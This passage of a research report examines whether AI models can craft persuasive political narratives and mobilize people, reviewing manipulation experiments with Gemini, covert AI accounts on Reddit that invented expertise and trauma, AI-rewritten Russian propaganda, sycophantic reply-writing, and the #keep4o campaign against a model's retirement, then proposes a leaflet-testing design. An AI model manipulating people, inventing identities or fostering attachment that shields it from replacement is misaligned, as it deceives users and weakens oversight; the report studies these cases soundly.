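The petition experiments measured how well models got people to act, but not whether they did so fairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines both. It defines harmful manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. It separates a model's efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it) from its propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics).

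The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. In each experiment, a third of the participants turned over cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. For the rest, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics.

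The policy task is the closest to political mobilization, and had 3,603 participants. Participants discussed or read about a policy such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. They then said whether they would anonymously sign a petition, and whether they would give part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups and told participants the truth afterwards.

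| Outcome in the policy task | Cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a petition for the side argued | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a group on the side argued | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The model was better than the cards at getting signatures in both conditions, but the differences in donations were too small to distinguish from chance. These gaps look small compared with Hackenburg's, but Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with written arguments for the same side, whereas the petition experiments compared it with a chat about an unrelated topic. A few well-chosen cards might therefore achieve much of what a persuasive chatbot does.

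The petition result also mixes persuasion with mobilization. Participants saw only a petition that agreed with their final opinion, and a signature counted only if the petition supported the side that the model or cards had argued for. A model could therefore collect more of these signatures by changing people's minds, without making anyone more willing to sign a petition. Among people who started on the other side, 46% switched after talking to the model that was not told to manipulate, compared with 31% after reading the cards.

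In the policy task, Indian participants were more likely to sign and donate than British or American ones, although their existing beliefs were less likely to have become stronger. Differences in action again didn't match differences in belief. Americans and Britons signed at similar rates, but Americans donated more often. These results don't show that models have more influence in India, because the comparisons between countries combine people who talked to a model with people who read cards, and the policies differed too. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions, or to say that they would.

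### More manipulation, similar results

To measure how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had another model search the policy conversations for eight of them, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, pressure to conform and unfair blame of another group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

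The exact rates are uncertain because the model that labelled the conversations was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts also agreed poorly with its labels on some of the difficult cases. But it used the same method to label both kinds of conversation, so the large gap between their rates is probably real.

One version of the model used a manipulative tactic in more than three times as many responses as the other, yet almost the same share of people signed. An evaluator who only counted tactics would have rated that version as much more dangerous. The same evaluator could also underrate the danger of a model that makes an effective, reasonable case for a harmful cause, because the model would get a low propensity score.

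Instructions to manipulate did make a difference elsewhere. In the health task, 55% of people who had preferred the other supplement switched when the model had these instructions, compared with 41% without them. The instructions also strengthened existing preferences in the investment task. It is safe to conclude that the number of tactics doesn't reliably predict influence, but not that manipulation never works.

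Some tactics may reduce influence. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model appealed to guilt or fear, which fits the finding on guilt in the donation conversations. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it unfairly blamed a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. This resembles the success of specific blame among protesters, and it would be worrying if blame moved people whether or not it was fair. But these are correlations, and the researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

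Akbulut and colleagues studied only conversations between one person and one model, and acknowledge that this covers only part of the concern about manipulation of groups. They did not study people using a model to write campaign material, which is how the library's organizers would probably use one. In Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) also warns that behaviour in these controlled settings doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

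### Actions that these experiments leave out

A movement needs members who think of themselves as "we", and neither the petition experiments nor the Google DeepMind experiments tested for this. The closest they came was identity labelling, which tells someone that they are the kind of person who acts. Participants never met and could not see whether anyone else had signed. They also had no reason to ask a neighbour to join, so the experiments can't show whether a model's account would spread beyond the people who talked to it.

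The real petitions also came from organizations that already had a name, staff and supporters. A participant who hesitated to trust a chatbot could still trust Save the Children. Someone using a model without an organization would lack that credibility. Google DeepMind's invented groups suggest that a petition doesn't need a famous name behind it when signing requires no sacrifice, but the participants believed that the researchers were working with those groups.

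Another open question is whether models can move people to act repeatedly. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another chance to donate. Neither the model's conversations nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on this second decision. However, nobody had stayed in touch with the participants in the meantime, as a real charity would have.

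All these participants were also paid for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally.

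The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of this group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to encourage the subject. Eight weeks of conversations shifted this group's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation that openly argued about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues measured attitudes, not action, but an argument can't move people to act if they never encounter it.

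This result applies most directly to a company that secretly slants its chatbot. A campaign's own chatbot would mostly attract people who already cared about the subject. That would seriously hurt its ability to change minds but matter less for getting signatures, since most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether talking to a language model makes people more likely to vote, volunteer or join a protest. Voting would be a useful test because it takes more effort than signing, and official records show who voted. For comparison, Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that ordinary text messages sent before the 2018 American midterm elections raised turnout by only 0.25 percentage points, or about 2.5 more voters per thousand people.

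A conversation might raise turnout more than a single message, but such small effects are hard to detect. If about half of the people would vote anyway, researchers would need roughly 600,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 percentage points. They would need fewer if they knew who had voted before.

Campaigns have begun to hold such conversations on a large scale. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can have thousands of text conversations with voters in a day, including for Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry expect these conversations to transform campaigning, while others think that political texts are an annoying tool that AI won't improve. A campaign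 could test whether the conversations increase turnout by leaving a random group of voters off its list and later comparing how many people in each group voted.

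## What happens when model-written narratives circulate

In the experiments on attitudes and action, researchers chose who received a message and made sure they read it. Outside the laboratory, people may never see a narrative, and those who do may also read competing accounts and hear arguments against it.

People who report on AI and politics often confuse output, reach and effect. Output is how much text or video someone produces, reach is how many people see it, and effect is how it changes those people's beliefs or actions. Suppose the library campaigners use a model to write 300 letters to the local paper, which prints two, and 4,000 people read them. The output is 300 letters, the reach is 4,000 readers, and the effect is the number of readers who changed their minds or came to the council meeting because of the letters. The campaigners can count the letters they produce, but they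 need a comparison group to measure the effect.

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites Poynter. We can't tell from the total whether these ads won more votes than ordinary ones would have, or how often a model wrote the message. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

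### Invented speakers on a debating forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. For each post they answered, models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and the researchers posted it. For some replies, they also had models guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

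The people on the forum had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI. Some accounts made false claims of professional expertise or personal trauma. The researchers finished the experiment before telling the moderators in March 2025, so the outcry did not cut it short, contrary to some descriptions. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The study's leader received a formal warning.

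The moderators released the AI accounts' comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. About 75% cited an outside source, such as a study or a law, and about 65% appealed to personal experience. In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. The AI accounts used both more often than human writers did, and favored outside sources.

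This comparison is rough because the human figures come from other discussions. The label for experience may also have been applied too broadly. Jaidka and Ahmed defined it as a first-person claim, but two of their printed examples contain only general arguments, one of them about why schools need detention.

Even so, the forum comments qualify the finding that model-written essays draw less on personal life than human ones. Models may leave out personal experience by default, but they can invent plenty of it when someone instructs them to persuade and selects the best of many attempts.

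On an anonymous forum, readers know a speaker mostly from what the speaker writes, so a model can invent both the speaker and the message. Articulator credibility therefore depends much more on the text than it does in a town where people know each other. At the library meeting, people would soon notice that nobody had met the retired librarian. An invented experience could also match a reader's daily life as closely as a true one, especially if the model draws on the reader's old posts. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether readers recognized their own lives in the comments.

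The forum provides some evidence that the comments persuaded people. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. If the accounts were equally active, that is roughly one delta for every four to eight comments. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments that won deltas with those that didn't, so we can't say whether the citations or the invented lives helped.

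The accounts also never had to sustain a narrative. They posted in 1,515 separate discussions, on subjects ranging from democracy to Costco's roast chicken. A movement's speakers would have to tell compatible stories about the same grievance and defend them for months.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site, but its journalists were fictional. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines 22,889 of its articles from that year. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories from other sites almost word for word. After that, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite them.

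The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. In one note, the model described an article as critical of American support for the war in Ukraine and cynical about NATO. In another, it wrote that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, as the instructions required. The operators chose the slant, and the model applied it to stories from Fox News and Russian state media.

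With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busiest earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months just before the change, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They also report that the range of topics widened, though one of their measures is the average number of topics mixed in each article, not the number of subjects the site covers. The operators did start to use a wider range of sources.

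The researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims, and neither the size of the increase nor the site's perceived credibility differed significantly between periods. The operators therefore seem to have increased their output without becoming less persuasive. The survey can't show how the site affected its actual readers, who had to find it themselves.

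DC Weekly's best-known story falsely claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress. The site helped to spread more than a dozen such carefully made fictions, and Wack and colleagues think that its stream of copied and rewritten news mainly served as a backdrop for these stories. If so, the model mattered less for writing the narratives than for creating articulator credibility by making their publisher look like a newspaper.

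After the operation was exposed, its operators soon launched very similar sites that posed as news outlets in other American cities. Propagandists can abandon one name and continue under another, so they may never have to answer their critics. The library campaigners can't do this, because the council and their neighbours know who they are.

### How far covert operations get

OpenAI regularly reports on covert influence operations it finds among its users. It rates them from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. An operation in Category 1 stays on one platform, one in Category 2 uses several platforms without reaching real communities, and one in Category 4 reaches mainstream media. The scale mostly measures reach, so a high rating doesn't mean that the operation changed anyone's mind.

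None of the five operations OpenAI described in 2024 rated above Category 2, but later ones got further. The table combines cases from three 2026 OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The case names are OpenAI's.

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | How far it got | Category |
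|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no visible engagement | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran), comments | Batches of political comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Trolling Stone (several countries) | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Some articles on regional news sites in Argentina | Low 4 |
| No Bell (probably Russia) | Long articles and posts about African politics | Articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
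| Bogus Bylines (Iran), articles | Improving articles and pitching them to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Mostly internal reports | False stories in the press, followed by official denials | 5 |

The two rows for Bogus Bylines are the most useful to compare because the same operators used the same company's models for both. People mostly ignored their comments, but editors published their articles, which gave them an existing audience. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though few of them may have read the articles. Among the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed, those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

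Dark Clark got furthest, although its operators usually didn't use ChatGPT to write campaign material. They ran a supposed research centre whose employees in Latin America apparently didn't know that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the employees' own research. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes one trick the operators claimed as theirs. They posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

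This hoax drew on an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, so it had narrative fidelity for Polish readers. It also had a supposedly official source. But the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warns against trusting their claims of success.

A front organization doesn't guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate "expert community" that had copied academic work and its own index of national sovereignty but seems to have reached relatively few people.

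The best evidence that reach depends on who posts a message comes from a single ChatGPT prompt. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked for seven tweets at once, and six of them later appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 on an account with 827 followers. Differences in wording may have had some effect, but they are very unlikely to explain a more than 2,500-fold difference in views.

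A message can also fit its audience well and fail to spread. In the operation that OpenAI calls Data Center Bandwagon, accounts in China generated comments blaming AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. The comments appeared under American identities, with links to genuine news about power prices. A coder would probably rate them highly for experiential fit and empirical credibility, since many Americans were already worried about their bills. But OpenAI found no evidence that they spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres, but this finding doesn't obviously serve it.

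Even a large view count may not mean that a narrative resonated with viewers. OpenAI reported that the YouTube channel of an operation it calls Stop News had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but found no sign that anyone had shared or cited the videos. Protesters in Ketelaars's surveys repeated their organizers' claims in their own words, which is much better evidence of resonance than a view.

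These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, so they may underrate skilled operators, who are harder to catch, and people who use other companies' models or run models on their own computers. Most of the operations also aimed to damage someone's reputation or create an appearance of support, not to get people to act together. We can't infer from their failures that a model would fail to help an open campaign with real members.

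### The same claim from many accounts

A movement's claims usually reach people from several sources. Someone who hears complaints about the library from a neighbour and a teacher, and then sees a poster about it in the bakery, might conclude that the whole town is angry. A model can create the same impression by rewording one message for hundreds of accounts.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the tactic on 1,200 people, using false claims from two real campaigns, one about the 2020 American election and one about the Covid-19 pandemic. Some participants saw posts that repeated a claim word for word, some saw versions that ChatGPT had reworded, and a control group saw other posts.

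People who saw the reworded posts gave higher estimates of how much of the public agreed with the broader false story than the control group did. Identical posts had no significant effect on these estimates, but the difference between the reworded and identical groups wasn't significant either, so rewording may not be more effective than copying. Neither kind of post significantly increased belief overall, although the reworded posts increased Republicans' belief in the exact claim more than Democrats'.

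Compared with the control group, people who saw identical posts were less willing to share them, while reworded posts had no detectable effect on sharing. Rewording might help an organizer mainly by avoiding the suspicion that copying arouses. The appearance of agreement could also encourage people to act, because they are more likely to join a campaign that they expect to succeed. Dash and colleagues did not measure action, and their participants saw the posts in one sitting, without counterarguments.

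Researchers who look for such campaigns online often can't tell whether a model wrote the posts. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) used 353,223 records from Telegram and Reddit to score sources on how limited their vocabulary was, how similar their messages were, how often they shared phrases with other sources and how much they posted in bursts. These are signs of coordination, and people can coordinate without AI.

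Rybar's Telegram channel received the lowest combined score in all six sets of events, largely because its posts are in Russian and so shared few phrases with English-language channels. But OpenAI found users generating posts for the Rybar network with ChatGPT. The score therefore missed a source with documented AI use, although people may have written most of the channel's posts.

### Who did the framing

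The influence operators decided what they wanted to say before they opened ChatGPT. Ordinary users may have a less definite view, which gives the model more room to shape it. The model may supply its own frame, or it may restate the user's frame in better prose.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second possibility. It examines millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average change would move a typical liberal or conservative into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Comments also became less hostile.

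The shift occurred mostly among people who commented less often, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI help. Comments that a model had probably helped to write were more likely than others to support the view of the post they answered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the people they talk to. If a resident pastes in a neighbour's angry post about the council offices and asks for help with a reply, the reply will probably reinforce the neighbour's framing and blame the council too.

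However, the researchers had to infer AI use from clues such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. They measured political slant by comparing words and phrases with those in speeches to Congress. A reply that repeats a post's partisan vocabulary would therefore look more partisan even if its writer's beliefs had not changed.

In other cases, models have contributed more of the ideas. During 2025, some people began posting mystical texts they had written with chatbots, full of references to spirals, recursion and awakening machines. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes users who published manifestos by their chatbots, founded online communities and argued for AI rights. Some also shared prompts meant to recreate a chatbot's persona in other people's conversations.

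Similar themes appeared in the chats of people who did not seem to know each other, which suggests that the models supplied much of the vocabulary. But people decided which texts to post, whom to invite and what to do next. Lopez worked from public posts, so we can't learn from her essay how many users received similar messages and ignored them. The spiral communities show that model-written ideas can attract committed followers, but not that a model could persuade an audience chosen in advance.

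The campaign to keep GPT-4o was closer to an ordinary protest. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users complained under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but without success.

The campaign had most of what Benford and Snow look for in a collective action frame. It blamed a named company, offered a simple remedy and concerned something its supporters used every day. Users could have produced this frame without help, even if some asked a chatbot to draft their posts. The model probably contributed mainly through months of earlier conversations that made people attached to it. A test that scored only the model's political writing would miss this influence, because people mobilized on behalf of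 the model rather than in response to an argument it had made.

Supporters also sustained the cause for about six months against a company that controlled the outcome, much longer than any persuasion experiment described here lasted. We don't know how much of that persistence came from the model and how much from users encouraging one another.

### Networks with no people in them

Some online communities consist entirely of AI agents, which are models that choose their own actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) studied Chirper.ai, a social network on which about 32,000 agents wrote seven million posts between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents began with a short description of their character. The agents kept a memory of their past posts and could follow, like and answer one another.

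The agents tended to follow others whose posts already resembled their own, and the resemblance grew about sixfold over a year of connection. This also happened among agents that started without a character description. The agents' posts drifted from their original descriptions, and some shared topics, such as #AIRights and #KillAllHumans, had little connection to those descriptions.

Hashemi and Macy interpret the growing similarity as evidence of social influence. That is plausible, though a change to the underlying models could also have made the posts more alike. The result suggests that a group of agents can develop common themes without a person writing them, which may help explain why the spiral texts had so much in common.

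We can learn much less from the agents about what human audiences would accept. The agents had no jobs, neighbours or electricity bills for a frame to relate to, and they risked nothing by repeating a slogan. If a thousand agents adopted the story of the quarrymen's reading room, we would learn that models repeat what other models write, but not whether one family on the new estate would come to the council meeting. Hashemi and Macy also found that the agents' posts became easier to distinguish from human writing over time, so a narrative that became popular among them may have become less like the way people talk.

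## How to build an evaluation of frame resonance

A full evaluation of frame resonance would score a narrative on all of Benford and Snow's criteria and also measure whether people repeat it, act on it and stick to it. The design described here is a proposal for one. Most of its parts come from existing experiments, but nobody has combined them, so a pilot study would have to check the invented numbers and thresholds.

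The test uses the library campaign because evaluators can learn a lot about framing from a local dispute without producing better propaganda. They would need to find real towns facing similar closures and adapt each leaflet to the facts of the town.

### Pairs of leaflets that differ in one way

If a leaflet brings people to a meeting, we can't tell which of its qualities mattered. The evaluators therefore start with pairs of leaflets that have the same length and number of claims but differ on one criterion. A panel from the target audience rates both versions on that criterion. Other members of that audience then each read one version, chosen at random, and the evaluators measure their response. To avoid circular reasoning, the evaluators fix the panel's ratings before the second group reads the leaflets.

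The table gives a pair for each criterion. It also includes specific blame, which did well among protesters.

| Criterion | How the two versions differ | Who judges, and how | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame consistency | Both promise to defend all public services, but one would pay for the library by cutting a bus route | Coders compare all the campaign's leaflets with one another and with its decisions | The campaign makes promises that it can't keep together |
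| Empirical credibility | One points to the scaffolding on the council offices, the other to a line in the budget | Residents name something they have seen or heard that supports the claim | Few residents can name anything |
| Articulator credibility | The retired librarian signs one, the café owner the other | Residents rate how far they trust each speaker on this subject | Residents trust the campaign's chosen speaker no more than an unnamed one |
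| Centrality | One appeals to children's schooling, the other to the 1930s brickwork | Residents say beforehand what they would give up an evening for | The leaflet appeals to something near the bottom of their lists |
| Experiential fit | One describes the Saturday queue for the computers, the other gives county figures on computer access | Residents say whether this has happened to anyone in their household lately | Most residents don't recognize the situation |
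| Narrative fidelity | One tells of the quarry workers' reading room, the other an equally true story that few people know | Residents tell the stories they know about the library before they read anything | Hardly anyone knew the story already |
| Specific blame | One blames the council, the other "financial pressures" | Coders identify the culprit, and residents say who they think is responsible | Residents can't say whom the leaflet blames |

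The last column describes how a leaflet can fail a criterion, but a criterion can also fail to predict resonance. If the panel rates the Saturday queue as much more familiar than the county figures but the second group responds to both leaflets the same way, experiential fit doesn't predict resonance in this audience. The evaluators should report this and stop using the criterion to predict success there.

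To measure centrality, evaluators ask residents what they would give up an evening for. A value's popularity is a poor guide to its centrality, as the "civil rights" wording showed. Narrative fidelity allows a stricter test, because the story of the quarry workers should help with the older families and make little difference on the new estate. If it helps equally in both places, the reason may be that the story is better told, not that it fits the older families' history.

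Frame consistency needs special attention when a model writes the leaflets, because the model can easily write a different one for every street. It might promise bus passengers that their route is safe and tell drivers that the money spent on the route could pay for the library. Each leaflet would pass a consistency check on its own, so coders should read them together. Some residents should also read two leaflets meant for different streets, as neighbours would if they compared their post.

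Fact-checkers should separately check the claims in every leaflet before residents read it, because a false claim can be credible. If a model writes a persuasive false claim, the evaluators should record it and leave it out of what residents read.

It is hard to write two versions of a leaflet that differ in only one way. If a writer replaces the Saturday queue with county figures, the leaflet becomes less emotional as well as less familiar. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) produces versions of texts by adjusting features inside a model, and warns that such changes are rarely "surgical". Asking a model to rewrite the leaflet doesn't solve the problem, because models learn which ideas go together in real writing, so an instruction to change one idea may change others too (*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*,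 2024).

Researchers can try to correct for unwanted differences statistically by turning each text into a list of numbers that describes its content, then comparing texts with similar lists. But a detailed enough list also reveals which version a text is, so the two versions no longer have similar lists to compare. Feldman and colleagues therefore first remove the information about the intended difference from the numbers. A simpler precaution for leaflets is to have coders who don't know the purpose of a pair rate both versions on all seven qualities, and to discard pairs that differ on qualities they weren't meant to. Evaluators should also write roughly ten pairs for each criterion, since an accidental difference in one pair is unlikely to recur in all the others.

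### Counting what readers repeat

The main measure of resonance is uptake, which adapts the method that Ketelaars used with protesters. Two coders break a leaflet into components, which are its separate claims about the problem, the culprit, the remedy and the reasons to act. Readers later answer open questions about the library, and the coders count how many components appear in their answers:

uptake = mentions / (readers × components)

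Suppose 200 people read a leaflet with 12 components, so there are 2,400 possible mentions. If the coders find 360, uptake is 360/2,400, or 15%. A rival leaflet, also with 12 components and 200 readers, gets 216 mentions, or 9%. On average, readers repeated 1.8 components of the first leaflet and about 1.1 of the second.

Several of Ketelaars's rules can be used unchanged. A component counts once per person, however often they repeat it and whatever words they use. Her questionnaire began with the open questions so that later questions couldn't suggest answers. Residents would likewise start by saying what is happening to the library, who or what is responsible and what should be done.

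The library test needs a fourth question about why anyone should help. Ketelaars left motivational framing out of her study partly because everyone she surveyed had already turned out to protest. Most residents will not have acted yet, so their reasons for helping are among the most useful things to learn.

Two more changes are needed because the readers are not protesters. A resident may mention a claim in order to reject it, for example by writing that the council is obviously not to blame, so coders should count only claims that the writer accepts. Some residents will also make the leaflet's points without having read it, so a control group should read about something else and answer the same questions. If the control group's answers contain 5% of the possible mentions for each leaflet, the leaflets have added 10 and 4 percentage points. The first leaflet then looks two and a half times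 as effective as the second, compared with less than twice as effective in the raw figures.

Leaflets with more components tend to score lower because people write a limited amount in answer to an open question. If the first leaflet had 24 components and its 200 readers still made 360 mentions, uptake would fall to 7.5%, even though readers had repeated just as many points. Similarly, in Ketelaars's data, each extra component was associated with about 4.5% fewer mentions of any given component.

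Length may explain the difference between her two Dutch student protests. The Amsterdam platform had 30 components and The Hague's had 18. Her estimate covers only components about problems and solutions, so some of the extra 12 may not count. But if only eight do, her estimate predicts that the average component would resonate about 31% less in Amsterdam, and the observed drop was about 30%. The evaluators should compare leaflets with the same number of components and report the average number of mentions per reader alongside uptake.

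Uptake measured right after reading could also be little more than memory, so the evaluators should ask the questions again a week later without showing the leaflet. When they calculate margins of error, they should treat each reader as the unit, because 12 answers from the same person are not independent.

### Who writes the leaflets

To learn what a model adds, the evaluators need four kinds of leaflet: those written by a model alone, those by an experienced organizer alone, those by an experienced organizer with a model, and plain factual ones that give the closure date, the council's reasons and the meeting time. Comparing the model's leaflets with the factual ones shows whether its framing does more than inform people. Comparing the leaflets organizers write with and without a model shows how much it helps experienced organizers. A fifth kind, written by residents who have a model but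 no campaigning experience, would more directly test the worry that people could start movements without an organization.

All the writers should receive the same council papers, interviews with residents, word limit and deadline. An organizer who has lived in the town for 20 years knows much that isn't in the papers. That knowledge is a fair advantage in a test of whether a model could replace her, but it would distort a test of writing skill. The evaluators could recruit organizers from elsewhere for the main comparison and also ask a few local ones to write leaflets.

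The human writers need an incentive to do well. In their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers £140 an hour and gave them the issues a week in advance. They also disabled copying and pasting so nobody could paste in chatbot text. An organizer who writes a leaflet at home could easily use a chatbot, so the organizers in the human-only group should work under supervision.

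The evaluation needs more than one leaflet from each source, because a good organizer can write a weak leaflet and a model can give very different answers to the same request. Twenty from each source, with the human ones coming from at least ten organizers, would make the comparison fairer. The evaluators should choose the leaflets by a rule set in advance. If they let the model write 50 drafts and pick its best, they should let the organizers discard drafts too.

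The evaluators should tell half the readers in each group who or what wrote the leaflet. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which messages moved views of policies by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no evidence that an AI label changed this. Nearly 95% of the people told that an AI or a person wrote the message believed the label, so ignored labels don't explain the result. But older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. If the people who go to council meetings are older than average, disclosure could matter more for a library campaign than it did for the participants as a whole.

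The evaluators should also report results separately for parents of young children, commuters, older families and people on the new estate, because the same leaflet may do well with some groups and badly with others.

### Measuring action, and how many people it takes

Since changes of opinion were a poor guide to signatures in the petition experiments, evaluators must measure action directly. Signing a petition is the easiest action to record. Evaluators should copy Hackenburg and colleagues, who sent each signature to the petition's own website without storing the person's name and email address. They should also measure an action that takes more effort, such as coming to the council meeting, where residents could hand in a numbered card that shows only which group they were in.

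They must decide in advance how small a difference they want to be able to detect. Suppose 20% of people who read the factual text sign, and the evaluators want to know whether a model's leaflet raises this to 25%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the leaflets were equally good, the test would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group.

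Detecting effects on rarer actions requires many more participants. In the library example, only 3% of the people who signed the petition came to the meeting. To detect a rise from 3% to 4%, the evaluators would need about 5,300 people per group. A study with a few hundred readers could fail to detect that a leaflet increased attendance by a third.

The formula also assumes that people's responses are independent, which isn't quite true when many people read the same leaflet. With 20 leaflets per source, about 55 people would read each one. If 1% of the variation in signing depends on which leaflet a person received, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (55 − 1) × 0.01, or 1.54, to about 1,680 people per group. Four groups would then need about 6,700 people from a single audience.

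Few small towns have that many parents of young children, let alone that many who would take part. Neighbours in the same town who received different leaflets would also talk to each other, which would make the leaflets' effects harder to tell apart. Both problems are reasons to recruit a modest number of people in each of many towns.

Splitting each group by whether the leaflets carry a disclosure label adds little to these sample sizes if the evaluators only want the label's average effect. If they want to know whether the label hurts the model's leaflets more than the organizers', they need about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size, so they may have to accept a less certain answer.

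### Whether the frame lasts

A campaign has to keep its supporters while opponents reply and circumstances change, so the evaluators could survey residents before they read anything, right afterwards, and again one, four and eight weeks later. But each survey reminds residents of the library. A random subset of each group should therefore skip the middle surveys, so the evaluators can check whether the questions kept residents thinking about the issue.

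The longer a study runs, the more participants drop out between surveys. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 83.7% of participants returned a week after a five-minute chat, and most of the chat's effect had faded by then. Velez and colleagues kept 81% of their participants to the end of eight weeks by paying them for each week of use and each survey. At that rate, evaluators who want 1,680 people in each group at the end would need to start with about 2,070.

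Results can be biased if more people drop out of one group than another. For example, if residents who disliked the model's leaflet stopped answering, the leaflet would look better than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues found different dropout rates between groups in two of their experiments, so they recalculated the model's advantage as if the missing people had differed in the way least favourable to the model, and the advantage remained. The library test should include the same check.

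After the first week, half of each group should read the council's reply. An experienced writer should prepare it with as much care as the campaign's leaflets, because a weak reply would not test the leaflets well. Suppose uptake of the first leaflet falls from 15% to 6% among people who read the reply, while uptake of the second falls only from 9% to 8%. The second leaflet would be the better choice for a campaign with determined opponents, even though its uptake was lower at first.

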